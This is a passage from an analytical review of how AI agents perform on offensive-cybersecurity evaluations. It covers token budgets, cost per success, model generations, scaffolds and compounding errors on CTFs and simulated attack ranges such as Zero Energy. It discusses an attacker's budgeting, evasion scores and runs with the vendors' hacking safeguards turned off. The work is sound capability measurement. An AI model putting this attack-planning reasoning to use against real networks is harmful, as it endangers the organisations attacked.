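More recent data also show gains from spending more on CTFs, though not for every model. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. Both figures come from the same runs, and the agents did not know their budgets, so the comparison isolates the cap's effect well. Some of the extra flags may have come from shortcuts, which Milner and colleagues found to be common on Cybench. GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher cap because most of the challenges it solved cost less than $0.80.

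The same study also tested defence by having the agents search a company's security records and answer questions about past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 11% more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in these investigations depends more on choosing searches well than on budget size.

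Extra tokens can also stop helping much on software engineering tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from about 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Most failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes. Hacking agents can usually test whether an exploit worked, but agents on SWE-Bench Pro could also run code, so the ability to check is not enough by itself.

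### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. If each run costs $1 and 1% succeed, the cost per success is $100.

The next table gives invented figures for 100 runs on one challenge. Every 100 turns cost $1, and a run ends when it succeeds or reaches the limit. For simplicity, the successes in each row all come at that row's limit.

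| Turn limit | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | $100 | $50.00 |
| 200 | 20 | $198 | $9.90 |
| 400 | 30 | $358 | $11.93 |
| 800 | 33 | $638 | $19.33 |

At 100 turns, the evaluator pays for many runs that stop just before they would have succeeded. Doubling the limit to 200 turns brings 18 more successes, and the average cost per success falls sharply. Raising it to 400 turns brings ten more at $16 each, which raises the average. The last three successes cost about $93 each.

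The cost rises because successful runs stop and the others continue, so a growing share of the remaining runs are hopeless as the limit increases. AISI describes runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve with any budget. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose. Some long runs do still succeed, and the table includes successes even between 400 and 800 turns. We cannot tell from the rise in cost which of the three problems stopped the others.

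Testing only at the limit with the lowest cost per success can therefore underestimate what an agent can do. In the table, that limit is 200 turns, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss 13 of the 33 successes. DeepSeek v4 Flash shows the same pattern on Cybench. Raising the cap increased its cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45, and the extra challenges cost about $4.60 each on the same basis.

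Irregular reports success rates and costs for two of its own challenges. In one, which involved a misused encryption scheme, 1.7% of runs succeeded and the average run cost $3.81, or $224 per success. In the other, which required an agent to move between computers and exploit a known flaw, 4.16% of runs succeeded and the average run cost $40.18, or $965 per success. The second challenge cost more partly because its limit was 1,000 turns, compared with 100 for the first.

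Successful runs at the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, so most of the money went into failures. If the evaluators had stopped every run at $10 without losing any successes, the cost per success would have been at most about $240. These figures are uncertain because the 4.16% success rate is consistent with one success in 24 runs, and a second success would have roughly halved the cost per success.

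Single runs are fairly cheap even at high limits. With 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few harder challenges approaching $100. Costs add up when runs are repeated. At $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $7,100 for a single model.

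### How the tokens needed grow with task length

A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled human would take. In AISI's data on the cheapest successful runs, from its own 78 CTFs and METR's 211 software tasks, the relationship is a power law:

tokens needed = *a* × (human time)^*b*,

where *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. A twenty-hour task therefore needs between 8 and 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

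AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens. If an hour-long task takes 3 million, a twenty-hour task needs about 24 to 60 million. The next table shows what three token caps would allow under that assumption.

| Token cap | One-hour task | Twenty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 83% of the tokens needed | 4% to 10% of the tokens needed |
| 10 million | Enough for three full runs | 17% to 41% of the tokens needed |
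| 50 million | Enough for 16 full runs | Enough if *b* is 0.7, but not if it is 1 |

An agent capped at 10 million tokens can restart the one-hour task after a serious mistake, but it cannot finish the twenty-hour task even without mistakes. AISI's results on The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, fit this estimate. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

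The power law also helps explain why success rises smoothly with the budget. A test suite contains tasks of many lengths, and each increase in the limit lets the model finish a few more of them.

AISI's rough figures suggest a steeper relationship than its fitted exponent. It says tasks that take a human a minute need thousands of tokens, those that take an hour need millions, and those that take a week need billions. A literal thousandfold increase between a minute and an hour would imply an exponent of about 1.7. A 20-hour task would then need nearly 160 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, or over 470 million on the same assumption. Models have completed The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, so the fitted range is more plausible, at least up to 20 hours.

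Individual tasks can be far from the trend. On the same assumption, an eight-hour task should need between 13 and 24 million tokens. But AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so tasks that need more tokens than any evaluator allowed are missing, which could make the fitted curve too flat.

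### One long run or several short ones

An attacker or evaluator with 100 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 10 million. On The Last Ones, the ten short runs would almost certainly all fail, since no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs of 100 million tokens each.

On a challenge that an agent can solve quickly after a good start, short runs produce more successes per dollar. In the invented cost-per-success table, 100 runs with a limit of 800 turns cost $638 and produce 33 successes. The same money would pay for about 322 runs with a limit of 200 turns and produce about 64 successes.

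McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks outside security. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The next table gives the average scores of six models at the same total budget.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs, each a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
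| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget into several shorter runs helped greatly on the two sets of questions, where the agent had no tools and could answer quickly. It helped much less on the other three benchmarks, where the agent builds on its earlier work in a persistent environment. On TerminalBench, ten runs overtook one only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, so each run needed at least half a million. Hacking is more like the three benchmarks with persistent environments, but McFadyen and colleagues did not compare split and unsplit budgets on hacking tasks.

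*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a reason to split a very large budget across several runs. It compares coding agents on programming contests, using a chess-style rating based on relative performance. With independent attempts, this rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used. After the first few compactions, agents in a single long session improved no faster than that, whereas human experts improved faster. On the assumptions above, a 50-million-token run goes through about 11 compactions, so much of it may be no more productive than starting again. But restarting loses little on a contest problem, while in an attack on a network the new run must regain all the access the previous one had gained.

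A new attempt can also build on a failed one. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of using the same amount of computation, worth less than $36, on 36 high-school-level challenges. The success rate rose most, by more than 40% relative to a starting rate of 58%, when the model read its failed attempt, rewrote the instructions and tried again. Longer runs and repeated attempts with unchanged instructions were less effective.

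All these comparisons assume that the agent can retry freely. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can retry freely against a copied program, but not against a login page that locks an account after several failures. On a live network, a failed run may also alert the defenders or lead them to close the route the attacker used. Ten short attempts would therefore not be ten independent chances, and an attacker might get only one run, however many tokens remained.

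## Do newer models do better at the same limits, or use long runs better?

With the same number of tokens, newer models get further into a simulated attack than older models, and they also gain more when the evaluator raises the token limit. These two improvements are hard to separate, because a model that needs fewer tokens for everything will also seem to make better use of a long run.

### Eighteen months of models on the same ranges

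In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the token budget. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the previous one at the same budget. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and it rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off.

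The 59% gain was probably Opus 4.6's, because a 59% increase on its 9.8 steps gives 15.6, and AISI later reported that the model averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. If no model gained more than 59%, GPT-4o would have completed at most 2.7 steps with the larger budget.

| Average steps on The Last Ones | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | at most 2.7 |
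| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | about 16 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.6 adds about 8 steps at the smaller budget and at least 13 at the larger. The larger budget adds at most 1 step for GPT-4o and about 6 for Opus 4.6, so the gain from each change depends strongly on the other. Shapley values attribute about three-quarters of the total gain to the model and a quarter to the budget. Comparing two models released closer together would give the budget a larger share.

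GPT-4o could not realistically have caught up by using more tokens. If each tenfold increase in tokens added one step, it would have needed about 100 million times as many to match what Opus 4.6 did with 10 million.

Some steps take much more work than others, though. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that Folkerts and colleagues estimated for the whole range. (AISI now puts the total at about 20 hours.) On the 14-hour estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. The steps that a larger budget adds come later in the attack, so they may represent more work than the same number of earlier steps.

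Models improved much less on Cooling Tower. The most recent models in the study were the first to complete any of its 7 steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past 3.

### Why a faster model seems better at long runs

McFadyen and colleagues also compared how quickly their ten models' success on the 71 CTFs rose as the token budget grew. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), and all were still gaining at 50 million tokens. For each model, they calculated its success rate at the limit, the token budget at which its success rate first passed 5%, and its average gain from each tenfold increase in tokens after that point.

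They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how closely each quantity followed the models' release order. A tau of 1 would mean that the newer model had the higher value in every pair. Success at the limit and the gain per tenfold increase both had a tau of 0.944, which for ten models means that only about one pair was out of order on each measure. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, but this pattern was much weaker (tau of −0.36).

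The larger gains could mean that newer models use long runs better, or only that they need fewer tokens to make the same progress. As a run gets longer, the success rate often rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. The next table gives invented success rates for two models that follow the same curve, except that the newer one needs a fifth as many tokens to reach each point.

| Token budget | Older model | Newer model |
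|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 12% |
| 10 million | 12% | 27% |
| 50 million | 27% | 50% |

Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens adds 15 points for the older model and 23 for the newer one. The newer model gains more because it has reached a steeper part of the curve, not because it has any special skill at long runs. The older model would make the same 23-point gain between 50 and 250 million tokens.

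An evaluator can distinguish the two explanations by giving the older model a much larger budget and checking whether it catches up. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off before 100 million tokens and remained well short of what later models achieved, so speed alone can't explain the newer models' lead on that range. On the CTFs, the older models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a larger budget might close some of the gap.

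Mythos Preview also levelled off on The Last Ones, but at a high average. The other three models that McFadyen and colleagues examined there were still improving at 100 million tokens. These two plateaus seem to conflict with the steady rise that Folkerts and colleagues reported. But McFadyen and colleagues judged each model only by its gain between 50 and 100 million tokens, over five runs, so a plateau could be due to chance.

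Their tests outside security give some further evidence that newer models use long runs better. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting a budget into ten short runs. On a set of 12 FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, as one would expect if they were still making progress late in a run. But newer models also succeed more often in a single short run, which leaves less for the other nine to add and may explain part of the trend.

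### New tasks, fewer tokens and more consistent success

McFadyen and colleagues also divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of its runs that succeed on those tasks.

They fitted a separate regression for each part, using release date as a measure of model generation. They scaled the dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, then subtracted the average. Each coefficient is therefore the fitted change over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, for a task of average difficulty.

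| Part of the improvement | Coefficient for CTFs | What it means over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | 49 percentage points more tasks, or about 35 of the 71 |
| Efficiency | −0.599 | About a quarter as many output tokens per solved task |
| Reliability | +0.218 | 22 percentage points more successful runs on tasks within reach |

The efficiency regression uses the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so a coefficient of −0.599 means that token use falls to 10^−0.599, or about 25%, of its earlier level. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the calculation on the 27 CTFs that all ten models could solve. The coefficient for those tasks was −0.396, which means that token use falls to about 40% of its earlier level.

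They conclude that, across six benchmarks, reach and reliability account for most of the progress and efficiency for less. This fits hacking less well than the other subjects, because the CTFs had the largest efficiency gain of the six. A token saving of this size also raises scores under a fixed limit. If an older model needs 20 million tokens for a task, a 10-million-token cap stops it halfway. A newer model that needs 60% fewer tokens finishes with 8 million, so the evaluator records the task as one that only the newer model can solve.

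Most of the gain in reach came on harder tasks. The interaction between model generation and task difficulty implies a gain of about 72 points on tasks that models solve 30 points less often than average, but only 26 points on tasks they solve 30 points more often than average. Reliability also improved more on harder tasks. Older models already solved the easiest tasks almost every time, so newer ones had little room to improve on them.

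The token savings also seem to have been larger on harder tasks. According to the appendix, a positive interaction, such as the 0.766 for CTFs, means larger savings on easier tasks, but in the regression formula a positive value makes those savings smaller. The saving was smaller on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, which supports the formula.

Reach and reliability overlap. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs on a task has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, compared with 66% for a model that succeeds in 40% of runs. An improvement from 10% to 40% makes the model more consistent, but it would usually appear in these results as a new task within reach.

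The hacking data are also weaker because they come from outside the study's controlled design. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. For hacking, they reused results that AISI had collected earlier, with a similar set-up and a different group of models. If AISI improved its scaffold or tools between testing the older and newer models, that improvement would appear in the regression as a gain from newer models. Release date is also a proxy for other differences between the models, such as size. Mythos Preview was the newest model and an unusually strong one, so it probably has a large influence on the fitted trend.

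### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a range that, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

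Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems have separate Windows administration, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks attacks automatically. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

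AISI tested three OpenAI models. The results below combine figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
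| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. But the difference from Sol is far too large to be luck if Sol had a similar number of attempts.

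GPT-6 Astra got further through the range than Sol did. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did and cost about 60% less.

A tight token limit could have hidden the ability of the older model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the two models cost the same per token, GPT-6 Astra's median run used about 187 million. Under the 100-million-token limit that AISI set for The Last Ones, GPT-6 Astra would then have failed in most of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in most.

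Sol's failures are harder to interpret. A higher token limit might have helped if Sol was still making progress when its runs ended, but would have made no difference if it had already stalled, as Sonnet 4.5 did on The Last Ones.

The Astra models appear to have done more than work faster. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it had expected no model released in 2026 to beat Zero Energy.

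The range was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", although the agents still had no login details. The fault was in the range, so it presumably helped Sol as much as the Astra models, which would keep the comparison between them fair. But the test shows little about whether the models could have entered the network from outside.

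Several other conditions made the attack easier. No person or AI system responded to alerts, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were disabled, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

The lack of internet access may also have held the agents back, since they could not look up techniques or download tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

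### Where GPT-6 Astra improved over GPT-5.6 Sol

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models, Sol and the first Astra, on three other sets of hacking tasks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has ten multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic suite has 22 shorter, well-defined tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
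|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular calculated that successful FrontierCyber runs would also be much cheaper with Astra if the two models cost the same per token. Astra therefore did not get its extra successes by using more tokens on each one.

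Astra's gains over Sol were larger on the long scenarios than on the short tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Astra may have improved most at this coordination. However, Sol had scored 94% and 85% on two of the three groups of short tasks, so Astra could gain at most 6 and 15 points on them. Astra gained even more on easy FrontierCyber challenges, which also suggests that coordination is only part of the improvement.

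The difficulty labels, which reflect Irregular's predictions, are not very informative either. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The results don't show that Astra's advantage grows or shrinks with difficulty.

Evasion is the clearest exception to the improvement. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although both had plenty of room to do better. A new model can be much better at attacking networks and finding flaws but no better at avoiding detection. This matters for Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders.

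### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

A better model may need less help from its scaffold. A group of hacking scaffolds scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 12 points to 9, and the worst scaffold with GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the best with GPT-4o.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold in this comparison. The lowest score rose by 13 points and the highest by 10, narrowing the gap by three points, which may be because newer models make up for poor scaffolds. The evidence that scaffolds are converging is weaker, though, because chance alone could easily change the gap by that much.

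Other results still show large gaps between scaffolds. On short web challenges, PentestGPT v2 scored about 27 points higher than the next-best scaffold, using models released after GPT-5. On Wiz's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17 points higher in one scaffold than in another. Newer models may make some scaffold features unnecessary, such as Incalmo's ready-made actions for well-known flaws, but still depend on others, such as compaction.

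### What "a better model" could mean

When two models get different results with the same scaffold and limits, the difference must come from the models. But training can improve a model's knowledge, reasoning, tool use and persistence all at once, so comparing scores does not show which of these mattered.

Suppose a newer agent finds the saffron recipe in two turns instead of four. It may have known that people often keep old recipes in archives, reasoned from the file listing that the archive was worth checking first, or known a command that searches inside compressed files. An evaluator would record the same efficiency gain in each case.

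Reach and reliability are no easier to trace to a cause. A model that can recall how an unusual protocol works can attack it without internet access, which brings a new task within reach. A model that reasons well might work out the same facts through experiments, but would use more tokens. A model that makes fewer mistakes in its commands will succeed more consistently, even if its knowledge and planning are no better.

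The agents that succeeded on Zero Energy seem to have needed all four abilities. They drew on knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, reasoned about the results of their experiments, repaired their tools and worked for many hours. Sol may have lacked only one of these abilities, or been slightly worse at all of them.

Persistence is especially hard to isolate. A newer model may continue for longer because its developer trained it not to give up, or because it still has promising approaches to try. In the first case, an older model might achieve much of the same gain if a prompt or scaffold made it continue. In the second, the older model would probably spend the extra turns repeating failed attempts.

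## Do failures build up over long chains of actions?

A long attack may fail because small risks of error add up. In the simplest model, each of *n* stages succeeds with the same probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

On a range with 32 stages, such as The Last Ones, raising *p* from 93.1% to 97.9% lifts the success rate from 10% to 50%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest chain an agent can complete at a success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) stages. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 stages if *p* is 99% and 693 if *p* is 99.9%. A model that finishes a range may therefore be only slightly more reliable at each stage than one that never does.

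The formula assumes that every stage is equally risky and that the agent never corrects a mistake. AISI's results on The Last Ones fit the assumption of equal risk only loosely. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which matches a *p* of 95.3%. An agent with that *p* would finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished three attempts in ten, which implies a *p* of 96.3% and an average of 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Both differences could be due to chance. Riskier later steps could also explain them, and Folkerts and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about three times as long for each of the last ten steps as for each of the first 22.

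### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to the time a human would need for a task instead of its stages. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software but also in cybersecurity, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

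This model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover badly from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under constant risk implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

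In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the risk is probably not constant after all. A new analysis of the same data had fitted the curve

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*),

where *t* is human time and *c* is a constant. If *k* is 1, the risk per minute is constant. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

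However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot show how the risk changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If the risk were the same across all tasks, it would succeed on only 25% of two-hour tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall in the second hour, even though it is constant within every task.

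Running each task twice can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant, two one-hour runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, which in the example is again 41%. If both short runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises within tasks.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clear fall in risk. The risk seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rise when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he used only tasks that people had timed. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. An apparent rise could therefore mean either that errors compound or that long tasks are harder for AI than the time they take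 people suggests.

Repeated runs also suggest that failure depends largely on which agent attempts which task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's sets of repeated runs, in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If agents mostly failed through occasional slips, more sets would have mixed results.

### When one mistake leads to another

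Sinha and colleagues tested whether models get worse during a long chain even when they are told exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best model tested at this stage, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant.

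To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models performed better with long records, but not with records full of mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that think before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that do not think.

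A hacking agent with a long record of failed commands could face the same problem, so thinking and compaction may help partly by weakening the influence of past mistakes. But the models in the arithmetic task got no sign that an answer was wrong. A hacking agent usually gets an error message or finds that its login does not work, and can try again.

### What retries do to the formula

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each stage on any one attempt and can retry after a failure. If its attempts are independent, its chance of completing a stage within *r* attempts is 1 − 0.2^*r*.

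| Attempts allowed per stage | Success rate per stage | Success rate over 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |

The agent is no better at any single attempt in the last row than in the first. Retrying adds little work, since an agent allowed three attempts needs an average of only 1.24 per stage. An agent that makes frequent mistakes can therefore still succeed with a higher run limit, provided it notices them.

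Retries work this well only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage and the next attempt's chance of success is independent of the failure. An agent that has locked an account, for example, cannot undo the mistake. An agent that misunderstands its target may repeat the same failed idea in slightly different forms, so more attempts hardly raise its chance of success.

Newer models seem to make better use of retries. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs from different models and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes more often instead of repeating the same action. They still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, or when they had to seek out relevant information themselves. Hacking agents often face both difficulties, because it is rarely obvious which part of a system has a weakness.

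### What went wrong in 200 failed runs

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five earlier scaffolds, before building their own agent, PentestGPT v2. They had tested these scaffolds with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers categorised the failures independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

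They recorded a capability gap if the agent described the right attack but could not carry it out, and a planning or memory failure if it had used its tools successfully but then chose or connected its actions badly.

| Type of failure | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Missing tool or wrong command | 26% |
| Capability gap | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
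| Planning or memory | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Planning or memory | Committed too early to one approach | 16% |
| Planning or memory | Kept exploring without moving on to an attack | 12% |
| Planning or memory | Completed stages but failed to link them | 12% |

Capability gaps made up 42% of the failures, and planning and memory failures the other 58%. On the XBOW web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On the GOAD network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were planning or memory failures.

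The share of failures caused by capability gaps depends heavily on which runs the researchers sampled. XBOW supplies 104 of the 122 targets in the three benchmarks. If XBOW runs had made up the same proportion of the sample, capability gaps would have accounted for at least 58% of failures instead of 42%.

The contrast between short and deep tasks is probably real, but depth may not be its only cause. Unlike the web challenges, GOAD requires an attacker to reuse stolen login details, so an agent can fail there by forgetting a password. The definitions also make planning failures easier to find in long runs, because a failure counts as a planning failure only if the agent has already used tools successfully. Almost any long run meets that condition, while a short run may end too early to meet it.

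Some failures also fit both categories. On one hard practice machine, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and failed 47 times to crack them without considering another way in, which looks like committing too early to one approach. PentestGPT v2 abandoned the cracking and got in by another route, but it also had an unusual fact from its reference library about how the website compared passwords, and the older agent may have needed that fact as much as a better plan.

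In Deng and colleagues' experiments, better tools removed a smaller share of XBOW failures than the 68% that they count as capability gaps and say better tools would fix. Giving the original PentestGPT the missing tool documentation raised its success rate on XBOW from 27% to 38%, which removed about 15% of its failures. In the later ablation, the full tool layer removed about 30% of the starting agent's failures. So either many failures that look like tool problems also have other causes, or the new tools were still inadequate.

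### Does forgetting cause the failures?

Forgetting accounted for 18% of the failures in this study, and the external memory in PentestGPT v2 seemed to help on all three benchmarks. But Lovelace and colleagues gave their agents extra notes on earlier findings and saw no improvement.

The newer agent in the experiment keeps all its findings in a database, but at each decision its planner receives only the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, six recent observations and whatever the current task depends on. In a long run, older findings are left out, and the planner may explore the same things again. The notes let it look up those older findings.

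The three targets were too short for this to matter. The agent solved them in an average of three to nine planning decisions without the notes. On one machine, the average fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the notes. But there was no repeated work for the notes to prevent, and with three runs per condition the difference could easily be chance. In the older version of PentestGPT, which had to write its own notes, the notes nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle without improving the results. Lovelace and colleagues tested that version's notes only on the easiest machine, which it solved every time anyway.

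They then ran the newer agent, with Claude Opus 5 and without the notes, three times on a longer practice machine called Enigma. The agent used all 60 of its allowed decisions each time and never gained a foothold. Each run contained 24 to 26 tasks that listed parts of the system and 27 to 32 that tested them. Two runs had no exploitation tasks on record, although one of these had lost such a task when the target crashed and had to be restored. The third had four, which all failed.

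The agent never set the same objective twice, but it returned 20 to 25 times per run to the same two parts of the target, each time with new evidence and a slightly different question. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the planner kept subdividing the problem instead of committing to an attack.

This is evidence against forgetting as the cause, but it does not establish that planning was the problem. An agent that has found no weakness may reasonably keep exploring, because it has nothing to exploit. The scaffold may also encourage small tasks, because it lets the planner add only one task at a time. Its maintainers saw the same behaviour in their own run on Enigma.

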